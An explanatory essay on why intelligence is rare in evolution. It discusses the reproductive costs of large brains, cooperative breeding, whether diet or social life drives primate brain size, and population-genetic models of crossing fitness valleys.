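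This fits the evidence, but birds differ from mammals in other ways that could produce the same result. There are more bird species, so large brains have had more chances to evolve. Flying animals can also escape many predators, so they live long for their size and have more time to benefit from learning. Counting lineages cannot separate these causes. Comparing r_max between species with and without help provides more direct evidence, because it tests the step in the argument about reproduction.

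Isler and van Schaik found that species with more allomaternal care have larger brains, both across placental mammals and within carnivores and rodents. Non-human primates are an exception. Their extra energy goes into having more infants, and the species that receive the most help have smaller brains than those whose mothers raise infants alone. Marmosets and tamarins are the clearest case, since whole family groups carry and feed the young. Isler and van Schaik suggest that this help contributes little to brain growth because helpers mostly carry infants, and much of a monkey's brain growth happens in the womb, where helpers cannot contribute.

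Help may also need to be reliable, because help that comes only in good years cannot meet a brain's constant need for energy. Neuroscience News' *Fathers aid development of larger brains* quotes the biologist Sandra Heldstab, who worked with Isler, van Schaik and Judith Burkart on a study of which helpers matter. Heldstab concluded that among mammals other than humans, only fathers are dependable helpers. Help therefore does not automatically lead to larger brains, because a mother may put the energy it spares her into extra young instead.

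### Selection within a population and the extinction of lineages

A low r_max does not by itself stop larger brains from evolving, because selection depends on how well animals reproduce relative to others in their population. In a population of roughly constant size, the net reproductive rate, R0, better predicts which variants will spread. R0 is the average number of daughters a newborn female has over her life, and the average includes females that die before they can breed. If R0 is below 1, the population shrinks.

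R0 and r_max can move in opposite directions because r_max ignores early deaths. Suppose that adults live until their last birth, and that half of the faster ape's daughters survive to breed while 80% of the slower ape's do, perhaps because a cleverer mother protects them better. R0 is then 1.45 for the faster ape and 1.75 for the slower one. If these were two variants in one population, the slower one would spread even though its r_max would be a third lower.

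The grey ceiling is therefore a claim about extinction. Selection could favour larger brains even beyond the ceiling, but the resulting species would die out more often than their smaller-brained relatives. In the population-genetic formula given earlier, s would be positive and the variant would spread, yet few large-brained species would remain millions of years later. This still counts as a low payoff if fitness includes descendants in the distant future, but it is a different process from selection against large-brained individuals. It also does not require workable designs to be scarce, because the extinct lineages had already evolved them.

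### The survival of the young

Song and van Schaik set out to explain how large-brained primates could have evolved. Judging by the differences between species, an increase in brain size should delay and reduce births so much that R0 falls below 1. Selection would then have stopped brains from getting larger long before any ceiling mattered. They caution that differences between species may not match the effects of a larger brain within a population. They also suspected that earlier work had left out a benefit, the better survival of young animals.

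To test this, they gathered long-term records of wild populations of 18 primate species that people neither fed nor hunted. They found no sign that a longer childhood meant more deaths before adulthood, even though it leaves more time in which to die. In species with relatively large brains, more females survived to their first birth. Relative brain size one standard deviation higher went with survival 0.77 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.47 for body mass. The advantage was already present in the first year, when the figures were 0.61 and 0.42.

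Song and van Schaik think parents are responsible. Large-brained primates are better at spotting predators, raising the alarm and sometimes driving attackers off, and young animals fed by their parents need not take risks to find food. Adult females in the largest-brained species have few infants, but most of those infants survive. In *Comparative mortality and survival data for wild great apes*, another table from Emery Thompson's chapter, only 6% of female orangutans die before maturity, compared with 37% of female Virunga mountain gorillas. A gorilla's brain is at least as heavy as an orangutan's, so absolute brain size cannot fully explain the difference.

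This finding weakens the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Better survival of young cannot raise r_max, because Cole's equation already assumes that every daughter survives. But it does speed up a population's actual growth after a crash, which protects the species from extinction. With the survival figures in the example above, the faster-breeding ape's population grows at about 1.3% a year and the slower-breeding ape's at about 1.7%. A large-brained species that keeps nearly all its young alive can thus recover sooner than a smaller-brained one with a higher r_max. It remains vulnerable to anything its parents cannot prevent, such as a new disease, because it replaces lost young slowly.

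The sample is small, and brain size, body size and age at first birth are so closely correlated in primates that their effects are hard to separate. When Song and van Schaik used absolute instead of relative brain mass, the apparent effect of body mass changed from positive to negative. They trust the analysis with relative brain size because its variables are less correlated. They also warn that the benefit may appear only in animals with fairly large brains, or only where parents protect and feed their young, which would exclude most cold-blooded vertebrates.

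Matthew Zipple and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve brain size. Young primates often die if their mothers do, so a female can leave more surviving offspring by putting less energy into breeding and more into staying alive. In a mathematical model, this produced long lives, slow breeding and good survival of the young. An earlier study by Zipple's group, which the anthropologist John Hawks describes in *how the lives of mothers matter to offspring survival in wild primates*, supports the premise by showing that young primates in seven wild species depended on their mothers well beyond weaning. Large brains might simply be common in species that already lived long and bred slowly.

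Song and van Schaik made a preliminary test of whether the young of large-brained primates survive better because their mothers live longer. If so, adult lifespan should predict the survival of the young better than brain size does. It did not, and brain size remained a significant predictor when they included both. But their lifespan figures were maximum recorded ages, often from captive animals, which are a poor guide to how often wild mothers die. A fair test needs death rates for wild adults. The evidence that the young of large-brained primates survive better is fairly good, but the cause will remain uncertain until someone does that test.

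### How early *Homo* may have passed the ceiling

Isler and van Schaik tentatively put the ceiling for apes at a brain volume of 600 to 700 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains are well below this ceiling, and modern human brains are about double it. By the logic of the ceiling, humans should reproduce even more slowly than orangutans. But Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik point out in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* that humans reproduce faster than other great apes, despite taking much longer to mature.

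Cole's equation shows how large a difference this makes. Women who live by foraging have their first child at about 19, another about every three and a half years, and their last at about 41. They start later and stop earlier than either imaginary ape, but their births are close enough together that r_max is 0.041, slightly higher than the faster ape's. A mother could hardly manage this alone, because she would have to feed several dependent children at once.

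Fathers, grandmothers, older children and others help human mothers, and many of them bring food. *Cooperative breeding as a likely early catalyst of human evolution* compares this help, called cooperative breeding, with three other possible starting points for the growth of the human brain: walking upright, selection for more helpless newborns and a richer diet. It concludes that cooperative breeding best fits the evidence as the first step. Larger brains would have led to a "demographic dilemma", in which slower development made births too rare, if helpers had not let mothers have children more often.

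In their review, Isler and van Schaik propose instead that cooperative hunting came first and led to help with raising the young. They doubt that help from other females would have been enough alone. Cut marks on bones show that human ancestors were butchering large animals by about 2.5 million years ago. Isler and van Schaik argue that hunting or scavenging such animals took cooperation and yielded more meat than the hunters could eat at one sitting, so the hunters shared it, including with mothers and children.

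The evidence for either order is indirect. Bones can show that someone butchered an animal but not who ate it. Some *Homo erectus* skeletons from about 1.8 million years ago have healed injuries that would have been hard to survive without care, but this is better evidence that adults supported each other than that they helped with infants. Marmosets and tamarins evolved cooperative breeding without any increase in brain size. Human ancestors may have differed because their helpers provided food as well as carrying infants, and because much of the human brain's growth happens after birth, when helpers can feed the child. In either order, having more adults feed each child allowed brains to grow beyond a size that would have been dangerous for other apes, without requiring a new kind of brain.

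### Whether large brains cause slow lives

The argument so far assumes that large brains slow reproduction and that long lives partly make up for it. Barton and Capellini's results support the first assumption but cast doubt on the second. In their data, larger-brained mammals lived longer and bred later, but neither link was statistically significant once they controlled for the combined length of pregnancy and suckling. They conclude that larger-brained mammals live longer and breed later because their brains take a long time to grow, and that there is little reason to treat a long adult life as a specific benefit of being clever.

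González-Lagos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a larger sample. They too considered pregnancy and weaning, but only age at first birth improved their prediction of lifespan, and brain size still mattered alongside it. Part of the disagreement may come from the quality of the data. Isler and van Schaik note that when several traits change together, a statistical model tends to give most weight to whichever was measured most accurately. Biologists can measure a pregnancy to within days, but the figure for a species' maximum lifespan depends on the oldest individual anyone happened to record. Lifespan could therefore drop out of Barton and Capellini's model even if it matters. But if Barton and Capellini are right, large-brained mammals have less to make up for their lost births, and the survival of their young becomes more important.

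One of their findings tentatively supports the cooperative-breeding account. Human brains grow far more after birth than the length of suckling would predict, about three standard deviations more than in a typical mammal. We would expect this if food from helpers had partly replaced the mother's milk, although the study did not test that explanation.

The psychologist Tobias Grossmann, in *What Came First* (2026), questions whether brain growth caused the long human childhood. He argues that childhood lengthened first, in ancestors with small brains, and that larger brains followed. His earliest example is the Dikika child, an *Australopithecus afarensis* from about 3.3 million years ago, whose ape-sized brain seems to have grown over a long period, as a modern child's does. At Dmanisi in Georgia, early *Homo* from about 1.77 million years ago had slowly developing teeth and brains a third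 to a half the size of ours, at or below the supposed ceiling for apes. *Homo naledi*, which survived until a few hundred thousand years ago, had human-like rhythms of tooth growth and a brain of 465 to 560 cubic centimetres. Grossmann's preprint *Childhood First* adds the reverse case of Neanderthals, whose teeth developed faster than ours although their brains were at least as large.

Grossmann thinks cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the parents help care for children, made the long childhood possible. Chemical traces in the teeth of *Australopithecus africanus* suggest that infants stopped relying on milk at six to nine months and yet survived hard seasons, so someone was probably feeding them. He also reports computer simulations in which childhood lengthened without any increase in brain size. These show that this could happen, but the simulations are built on the assumption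 that children benefit from such care, which is part of what fossil evidence is needed to establish.

If Grossmann is right, the grey ceiling needs some revision. A slow childhood lowers r_max whatever the size of the brain, so small-brained ancestors would already have reproduced slowly and needed helpers. A later increase in brain size might then have caused little further delay, and the comparison between living species would exaggerate how many births early *Homo* lost to larger brains. However, the fossil evidence comes from very few individuals, and teeth are an imperfect record of how fast the brain grew. The evidence also concerns a single lineage, so it does not explain why brain growth matches the length of pregnancy and suckling across so many other mammals. Grossmann and the researchers he criticises still agree that help from other adults came before the largest increase in human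 brain size.

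## What larger brains pay back in food, social life and survival

A larger brain can spread only if it brings in enough food or prevents enough deaths to make up for the energy it uses and the lower birth rate that comes with it. Nearly every benefit biologists have proposed depends on an animal learning something or working it out for itself. But many animals do well on instinct, and learning is better only under certain conditions.

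### When learning pays

Learning is an advantage only when the best behaviour changes too quickly for instinct to evolve to match it, but stays the same long enough within one life to be worth learning. Dornhaus takes this condition from Stephens (1991) and Dunlap and Stephens (2009).

A simple calculation shows why both halves of the condition matter. Suppose that two kinds of flower grow in a meadow and only one contains nectar. A bee with an inborn preference picks the right kind with probability p, the chance that the flower its ancestors fed from still has nectar. A bee that learns spends a fraction c of its life finding out, and gets nothing during that time. Afterwards it picks correctly with probability q, the chance that what it learned is still true. Learning pays if

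(1 − c) × q > p

If learning takes up 10% of the bee's life, the results are as follows.

| When the right flower changes | p | q | Success by instinct | Success by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Between generations, but not within a life | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| At random from one visit to the next | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 45% |

The cactus bee described earlier is in roughly the first situation. A bumblebee is closer to the second, since the flowers around its nest depend on where and when it hatches. In the third, nothing a bee learns stays true, so learning is no better than guessing. Dornhaus gives sticklebacks as a real example of unreliable information. Those in open water have no dependable landmarks and have not evolved the ability to navigate by them, while those near lake bottoms are very good at it.

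A useful skill may not evolve if another one already solves the same problem. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own by very slight differences, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. Dornhaus thinks this is probably because the warblers reject so many cuckoo eggs that they seldom meet a chick, and so gain little from recognising one.

None of this requires a large brain. An insect has on the order of 100,000 neurons, and a bumblebee can still learn to get food out of tunnels and mazes. For evolution to favor a larger brain, it has to bring some further benefit by solving problems that a small one can't solve as well.

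### Finding and extracting food

Leaves are easy to find in a forest, but fruit ripens in different trees at different times, so an animal that remembers where and when to look wastes less effort. WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains?* (2017) compares two kinds of monkey that live in South American rainforests in groups of about 10. Howler monkeys spend the day eating leaves. Spider monkeys set out in small parties shortly after sunrise to look for ripe fruit, and they have larger brains.

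In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared brain size with diet and social life across 144 primate species. They found that fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size.

Eating fruit might make a large brain useful, or it might only help supply the energy one needs. DeCasien accepts both possibilities in Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Finding fruit and getting it out of its skin may take more flexible behaviour than eating leaves, but fruit is also a richer food, which would help meet a larger brain's energy needs.

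Some animals also have to get their food out of shells, husks or wood, which biologists call extractive foraging. *The brain's bootstrapping problem and its consequences*, by van Schaik, Song and colleagues, cites evidence that larger-brained species can do this, and that larger-brained primates and birds more often invent new ways of feeding. Brain size is less clearly linked to particular skills. When Isler and van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2014, researchers had connected tool use and manual dexterity with the size of the cerebellum, the folding of the cortex or the proportions of the brain's parts, but not with the size of the whole brain.

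### Keeping track of companions

An animal that lives in a group has to remember who its allies and rivals are and how they get on with each other. According to the social brain hypothesis, this is the main reason primates have large brains. Unlike the problem of finding fruit, social problems can get harder as brains evolve. If an animal's rivals become cleverer, it may need a larger brain just to keep its place, so each increase in brain size could favour another.

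The best-known evidence comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who in 1992 compared 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). He divided the volume of the neocortex, the part of the cerebral cortex that dominates primate brains, by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio was higher in primates that live in larger groups and was unrelated to how much fruit they eat.

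Experiments on lemurs suggest that group life favours social skills in particular. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave two tasks to 96 animals from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. This supports the idea that social life favours intelligence, but weakens the case that social life favours the general problem-solving found in apes and crows.

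Several animals fit the hypothesis badly. Isler and van Schaik point out that orangutans have large brains although they spend much of their lives alone, and that hyenas live in complex groups but apparently haven't evolved larger brains. Lemurs seem to face much the same social problems as monkeys but have smaller brains for their body size. Supporters of the hypothesis later argued that close relationships matter more than group size. In birds, carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals, species that form lasting pairs tend to have larger brains, and supporters regard friendships between monkeys as equivalent to these pairs. The revised hypothesis covers more of the evidence but is harder to test, because researchers have to decide which relationships count in each kind of animal.

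### Surviving the unfamiliar

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains evolved for a more general benefit, helping animals cope with unfamiliar dangers and shortages. González-Lagos and colleagues used this hypothesis to explain why large-brained mammals live longer.

The most direct evidence comes from animals released in places where their species had never lived. González-Lagos and colleagues cite two studies by Daniel Sol and others, from 2005 and 2008, in which larger-brained birds and mammals were more likely to establish themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a similar result for reptiles and amphibians. Unlike most comparisons between species, these studies rule out the possibility that the success led to the larger brains, because the brains evolved before the animals were released. But people do not choose which species to release at random, and the ones they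 favour may have other advantages.

Larger-brained animals also seem to survive better where they already live. Among British birds, species with relatively large brains were less likely to decline in number. Van Schaik and colleagues report that larger-brained mammals and birds are better at avoiding predators, and that larger brains are linked to longer lives in mammals, birds and frogs, but not in reptiles. In primates, the benefit may extend to the survival of the young, as the previous section described.

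In a changeable environment, food shortages give a clever animal more chances to benefit from its intelligence, but they also make its brain harder to feed, as the smaller brains of primates with seasonal diets suggest. Flexibility helps an animal most where conditions change often enough to make it useful and the animal can still find enough food in the worst weeks by changing its behaviour.

### Diet against social life

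Before 2017, studies comparing brain size across primate mating systems had reached opposite results. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another found them in species where several males and several females live in a group and mate with each other. DeCasien noticed that both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. DeCasien's 2017 study used a larger sample and seemed to settle that diet predicts brain size better than social life does.

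Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz think that such tests set the wrong explanations against each other. Their 2017 paper, *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, sorts the proposals into causes, consequences and constraints of large brains. Diet could be any of the three. Their *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023) challenges the idea that it is a cause, asking "how big a brain do you really need to eat a fruit?" If living in larger groups favours larger brains, a species may have to switch to fruit to feed the brain, and diet will then predict brain size without causing it.

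They also deny that social and ecological explanations are rivals, since animals live in groups to solve ecological problems, such as avoiding predators. Their argument starts from an equation for lifetime reproductive success, which is the same quantity as R0 in the previous section:

lifetime reproductive success = Σ l_x b_x

Here l_x is a female's chance of surviving to age x, and b_x is the number of daughters she has at that age. Finding more food would mainly raise b_x, while living in a well-organised group would mainly raise l_x. Dunbar and Shultz cite evidence that lifetime success in larger animals such as primates depends more on how long they live than on how fast they breed. They add that chimpanzees could find enough food in the forests south of the Congo River but are absent, apparently because both lions and leopards live there.

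Their warning about cause and constraint is sound, but it applies equally to their own evidence. Primates may be able to live in large groups because they have large brains, in which case group size would predict brain size without causing it either.

Other researchers have repeated the comparison with different data and methods. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton) ran the same analysis on two sets of data about how primates live. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) tried all 63 combinations of six possible explanations, once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a method that accounts for the time brains take to adapt. *Why big brains?* tested carnivores as well as primates.

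| Study | Species | What went with a larger brain for body size |
|---|---|---|
| DeCasien and colleagues | 144 primates | Eating fruit instead of leaves |
| Powell and colleagues | About 100 primates in each dataset | A large home range in both datasets, and activity by day in one |
| Wartel and colleagues | 40 primates | Eating fruit and living long, in most combinations |
| *Why big brains?* | 83 primates | A varied diet, and larger or closer-knit groups |
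| *Why big brains?* | 85 carnivores | Having fewer young a year |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 primates | Not specialising in leaves, and a more complex mating system |

Powell and colleagues think their result counts against Dunbar and Shultz's account of diet. If fruit only supplied the energy for a larger brain, brain size should correlate more closely with diet than with home range (the area an animal ranges over), and it did not. But they do not conclude that home range is the true cause, because animals that eat fruit have to range widely to find it, which makes the two hard to separate.

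### Why the rankings keep changing

Researchers are arguing over a small part of the variation in brain size. In Powell and colleagues' two datasets, body size alone accounted for 77% and 73% of it. Adding home range, group size, diet, activity period and whether a species lives on the ground or in trees raised the figures to only 80% and 75%. Because these factors add so little, small changes in the data can change which explanation fits best.

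The data on behaviour are also rough. These studies usually use one number for a species' group size, but groups of yellow baboons in one study population ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Between different kinds of baboon, group size varies about 20-fold and home range about 100-fold. Powell and colleagues tested how much this matters by analysing two datasets with the same species, brain measurements and statistical method. Brain size was significantly associated with diet in one dataset and with home range in the other.

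The results also depend on which species are included. Much of the support for the social brain hypothesis comes from a small set of brain measurements that Heinz Stephan and others published in 1981. When Powell and colleagues limited their analysis to the species in that set, group size appeared in the best models from both datasets, but it was rarely important in the larger samples.

Some of the disagreement may come from which part of the brain researchers measure. In Wartel and colleagues' analysis, each explanation appeared in 32 combinations. The share of fruit in the diet significantly predicted whole-brain size in 26 of them, and the number of females in a group did so in only four. For the neocortex, the number of females was significant in all 32 and fruit in none. Both sides could therefore be partly right, if searching for fruit and living with others favour different parts of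 the brain. But Wartel and colleagues conclude that the data do not justify preferring any of the explanations they tested. Updating the data on behaviour could make DeCasien and colleagues' diet effect lose significance, and using other brain measurements could make group size significant.

The same data give little support to "Dunbar's number", the claim that the human brain limits people to social groups of about 150. When Wartel and colleagues recalculated the number with newer data and allowed for shared ancestry, the estimate fell to 22. Plausible values ranged from almost zero to about 310 million, so the trend among other primates is practically useless for estimating the size of human groups.

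Sociality has no agreed measure. In Grabowski and colleagues' best model, mating system and group size had opposite effects on brain size. Compared with species in which males live alone and mate with several scattered females, species that live in mixed groups with many mates were on course to have brains three times as large over the 73-million-year history of primates. Yet doubling group size slightly reduced brain size, an effect that came from lemurs and their relatives. A researcher who measured sociality only by group size could easily have concluded that sociality does not matter.

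Results also depend on how a study accounts for shared ancestry. Related species have similar brains partly because they share ancestors, so researchers have to estimate how much of the similarity is inherited. The usual method assumes that brains adapt at once to a change in diet or social life. Grabowski and colleagues object that a species that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. When they allowed for this delay, diet still mattered, but the pattern looked more like leaf-eaters losing brain tissue than fruit-eaters gaining it. The size of this effect across primates as a whole is uncertain. For species in mixed groups, leaf-eating is estimated to roughly halve the expected brain size over primate history, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate.

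More fundamentally, total brain size can hide large changes in how the brain works, because growth in one area can offset shrinkage in another. Primates that are active by day, for example, tend to have larger visual areas and smaller areas for smell than nocturnal ones. Healy and Rowe, in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, had already raised doubts about what brain size means after reviewing more than 50 such comparisons. The results still support the view that food and social life both favor larger brains in primates, but they do not show which matters more.

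### A model of the human case

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), González-Forero and Gardner tried to avoid the problems of comparing species by calculating what brain size should evolve under given conditions. In their model, each female divides her energy at every age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: working alone against nature, working with a partner against nature, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair.

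The researchers then varied how often each challenge occurred and looked for the mix that best reproduced the brain and body of an adult woman. The closest match was 60% ecological challenges faced alone, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals.

These percentages describe how often females face each challenge, not how much of the brain's growth each one caused. In the model, adding cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills and invest less in her own. Competition did not explain the growth either. An arms race could collapse, because when rivals had large brains, energy could become so hard to win that females did best to stop investing in growth and breed early. González-Forero and Gardner conclude that ecological challenges drove the expansion of the human brain, and that social ones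 on balance held it back.

Cooperation here means working with someone of the same age, so the result is compatible with evidence that help with feeding the young allows larger brains to evolve. But it conflicts with the idea that dealing with allies and rivals was the main reason humans evolved large brains.

The model produced a human-sized brain only if additional skills kept bringing in substantially more energy. If the benefit of each new skill declined quickly, no mixture of challenges produced one. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the benefit high by giving young people more to learn from others. In most animals, further learning may stop being worthwhile much earlier, even if they face similar challenges.

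The close match to human size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could adjust the shares of the four challenges, and the rate at which the benefits of skill fell off, to match only two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. A better test is whether the model predicts things they did not fit. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that humans, unlike other apes, put brain growth ahead of body growth, which keeps children small and vulnerable for longer. The model predicts the timing of human childhood, adolescence and adulthood well, but brain size early in life less accurately. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point, which seems right. Its most useful result is that plausible social pressures can fail to produce large brains once the model includes the energy that brains use.

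### Where a larger brain is a loss

If a monkey's brain uses 12% of its resting energy, a brain 25% larger would raise its resting energy needs by about 3%. A spider monkey might recover that energy by remembering which trees are in fruit. A howler monkey can find leaves without much searching, so a better memory would bring it little extra food, and the larger brain could lower its fitness. Isler and van Schaik use the word "filters" for conditions that stop the benefits of a larger brain from raising fitness. Their examples include a gut specialised for fibrous food, a highly variable climate, and the heavy predation that small animals face.

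If Grabowski and colleagues are right that leaf-eaters' brains have been shrinking, a shortage of workable designs cannot be the reason. The animals' ancestors already had larger brains, which shrank when their diet changed.

But these conditions alone do not explain why intelligence is rare, because many animals eat fruit, live in groups or face unfamiliar dangers and still have small brains. Van Schaik and colleagues think that most species would benefit from a larger brain if they could support it. They cite a study of 1,176 bird species in which social life and ecology explained little of the variation in brain size once the researchers accounted for how long parents feed their young.

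Like the evidence on energy, most of this explains why one animal has a somewhat larger brain than a relative with the same basic plan. We can learn much less from it about whether that plan was hard to evolve.

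## Why intelligence might be hard to build

Intelligence could be rare because evolution seldom finds a brain that works, even if a cleverer brain would raise fitness in most lineages and their young had enough food to grow one. Shulman and Bostrom call the extreme version of this idea Hard Intelligence, in which workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to the human level. Their Non-hard Intelligence makes the opposite claims.

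Working designs for intelligence might be scarce, or they might lie across a fitness valley that small improvements cannot cross, but neither difficulty implies the other. There might be thousands of good designs that small improvements never reach, or only one that a long series of small improvements can reach. Shulman and Bostrom also raise a third difficulty, that an animal's brain may work well but be a poor basis for greater intelligence because its design stops working well as it gets bigger.

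### Scarce designs

It is easier to calculate how long evolution takes to find a rare design when the design is much simpler than a brain. Many genes are controlled by switches, which are short stretches of nearby DNA that a particular protein attaches to. In *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear*, Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long it would take for a new eight-letter switch to arise by mutation in a 1,000-letter region of DNA in a human population. If all eight letters have to be right, and nothing in the region is already within one letter of the target, the average wait is 650 million years. If seven correct letters are enough, the average is about 60,000 years.

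Relaxing the requirement by one letter makes the wait about 10,000 times shorter, even though it increases the number of working sequences only from 1 to 25 out of 65,536. The wait depends mainly on whether a working design is one change away from something the animals already have. A region of 1,000 letters typically contains about four sequences that are one change away from meeting the looser requirement, but usually none that are one change away from meeting the strict one.

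Nobody can make the same count for brains, but there is a hint that few arrangements work. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic arrangement in the circuits that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals use for vision, smell, navigation and remembering sequences of events, even though their brains look nothing alike at first glance. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* says more generally that limited resources often leave living things with "forced solutions". But if several lineages arrived at the same arrangement independently, it can't have been very hard to find, even if there were few alternatives.

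### Crossing a fitness valley

Some designs need several changes that are useless or harmful until all are in place. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a signalling molecule and the receptor that detects it. A new version of either may be useless or harmful until the other changes to match.

The simplest valley takes two mutations. The first lowers fitness by δ, and the two together raise it by s. The formula given earlier for the rate at which new variants become established, 2Nμ × P_fix, needs only one alteration. In place of P_fix it needs p, the chance that a line of animals with the first mutation produces a double mutant whose descendants take over, before the line itself dies out. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*,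 give this as

p = √(δ² + 4μs) − δ

where μ is the rate of the second mutation. The formula applies when the population is large enough that the first mutation seldom spreads to every member by luck.

Weissman and colleagues explain why p is higher than one might expect. A line of mutants with no disadvantage has about a 1 in T chance of lasting T generations, and if it does, it grows to about T copies. The second mutation then has roughly T × T opportunities to occur. Most lines die out within a few generations, but one that lasts 1,000 generations provides about a million opportunities, enough for a one-in-a-million mutation to happen once. If the first mutation is harmful, selection stops the line from growing much beyond 1/δ copies. A 1% disadvantage limits it to about 100 copies and 10,000 opportunities.

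With the figures used earlier (N = 10,000, s = 0.01 and a rate of 10^-6 for each mutation), the results are as follows.

| Effect of the first mutation alone | p | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| No valley: one mutation gives the full 1% advantage | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| None | 0.0002 | 250,000 |
| Fitness 0.01% lower | 0.00012 | 400,000 |
| Fitness 0.1% lower | 0.00002 | 2.5 million |
| Fitness 1% lower | 0.000002 | 25 million |
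| Fitness 10% lower | 0.0000002 | 250 million |
| Fatal, so both mutations must happen at once | 0.00000002 | 2.5 billion |

If the first mutation toward a design lowers fitness very slightly, it hardly affects how long the design takes to evolve, but beyond about 0.1% the wait grows in proportion to the harm. For an animal with 20-year generations, a first mutation that lowers fitness by 1% means a wait of about 500 million years. If the design needs one more mutation, and that intermediate form is also 1% less fit, the wait becomes 10,000 times longer, or about 5 trillion years. Crossing such a fitness valley would be a hard step, meaning a change expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable.

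Fitness valleys look much harder to cross than they are if we ignore the intermediate lineages, which have only some of the needed mutations. In *The Edge of Evolution*, the biochemist Michael Behe discussed the malaria parasite's resistance to the drug chloroquine, which almost always involves two changes to one protein. He accepted that the parasite had evolved this resistance about ten times in fifty years, but argued that a similar adaptation was practically out of reach for humans and other mammals because they are far less numerous. Durrett and Schmidt (2008) replied in *Waiting for two mutations* by calculating the wait in a population of 500,000 animals with a mutation rate of one in a billion. If the first mutation does no harm, the expected wait for a particular pair is 31.6 million generations, about 31,600 times shorter than if both mutations had to happen together.

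Durrett and Schmidt estimated how long a population would wait for a pair of mutations that disables one genetic switch and creates another. For humans, their formula gives an average of 216 million years before the second mutation appears in anyone, and their simulations give 162 million. For fruit flies the figure is about 4,300 years, because flies are far more numerous and breed about ten times a year. Large-brained animals tend to have small populations and long generations, so a change that requires two such mutations may be easy for insects to evolve but very hard for apes.

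These figures are for one particular pair of mutations, and many other pairs might do the same job. Durrett and Schmidt point out that human switches can lie anywhere in a region of 10,000 to a million letters, which offers many more chances than the 1,000 letters of the earlier calculation. The formulas also describe asexual populations. In most animals, mating can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) found in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that mating may therefore help or hinder the process. The environment may also change. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) includes a case where one intermediate form has an advantage for part of a repeating cycle. During that part, the form can multiply, which gives the next mutation more chances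 to occur.

An easier improvement can also keep a population from crossing a valley. Ochs and Desai modelled a population that could either acquire a single beneficial mutation or cross a valley to a better design, but not both. Suppose the better design gives a 1% advantage but requires a first mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, while the easy mutation gives a 0.5% advantage. With the population and mutation rates in the table, the easy mutation would win more than 999 times in 1,000. In the same way, an instinct that works fairly well could keep a lineage from evolving a more flexible way of solving the same problem. Ochs and Desai found that populations of intermediate size are most likely to take the easy step. In small populations, a harmful mutation can spread by luck, and very large ones produce so many mutants that the second mutation soon follows the first.

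How much this explains depends on how common such valleys are. A fitness landscape is a map of which genetic changes raise or lower fitness, and Weissman and colleagues say that very little is known about what these landscapes are typically like in nature. Nobody has such a map for the changes that turned a simple nervous system into a human brain.

### Why a valley belongs to both explanations

Intelligence on the far side of a fitness valley would increase fitness, as the design-difficulty explanation requires. But the steps towards it lower fitness, as intelligence itself would under the low-payoff explanation. A biologist studying a population at the edge of the valley would find that every available increase in intelligence lowered fitness, and might reasonably conclude that intelligence isn't beneficial.

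The next step toward intelligence could be harmful either because intelligence has a low payoff or because the intermediate stages form a fitness valley, in which animals do worse before they do better. One way to tell these apart would be to give a few animals the complete design, though nobody can do this with brains. Their descendants would dwindle if the payoff is low, and take over if a valley was the obstacle.

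The evidence on energy suggests where a fitness valley might lie. If larger brains raised fitness only when parents fed their young for longer, and longer feeding raised fitness only when the young had larger brains, evolution would have to cross a valley to get both. However, extra help with the young can raise fitness without larger brains, as it does in marmosets and tamarins. Once parents feed their young longer for some other reason, larger brains can evolve without crossing a valley.

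*Transitions in cognitive evolution* applies the same reasoning to the organisation of the brain. It proposes five major changes in how nervous systems process information, each of which made new kinds of learning possible. Selection acts only on present advantages, so those later benefits can't explain why the changes spread. The paper suggests that each change spread because it let animals use fewer resources to do something they already did. It presents this as an account of how the changes could have happened, and direct evidence is scarce because brains don't fossilise. If the account is right, selection favoured every step across at least some apparent fitness valleys, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Cumulative culture may also have involved a valley, if learning from others is useful only once they know something worth learning.

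### Brains that don't enlarge well

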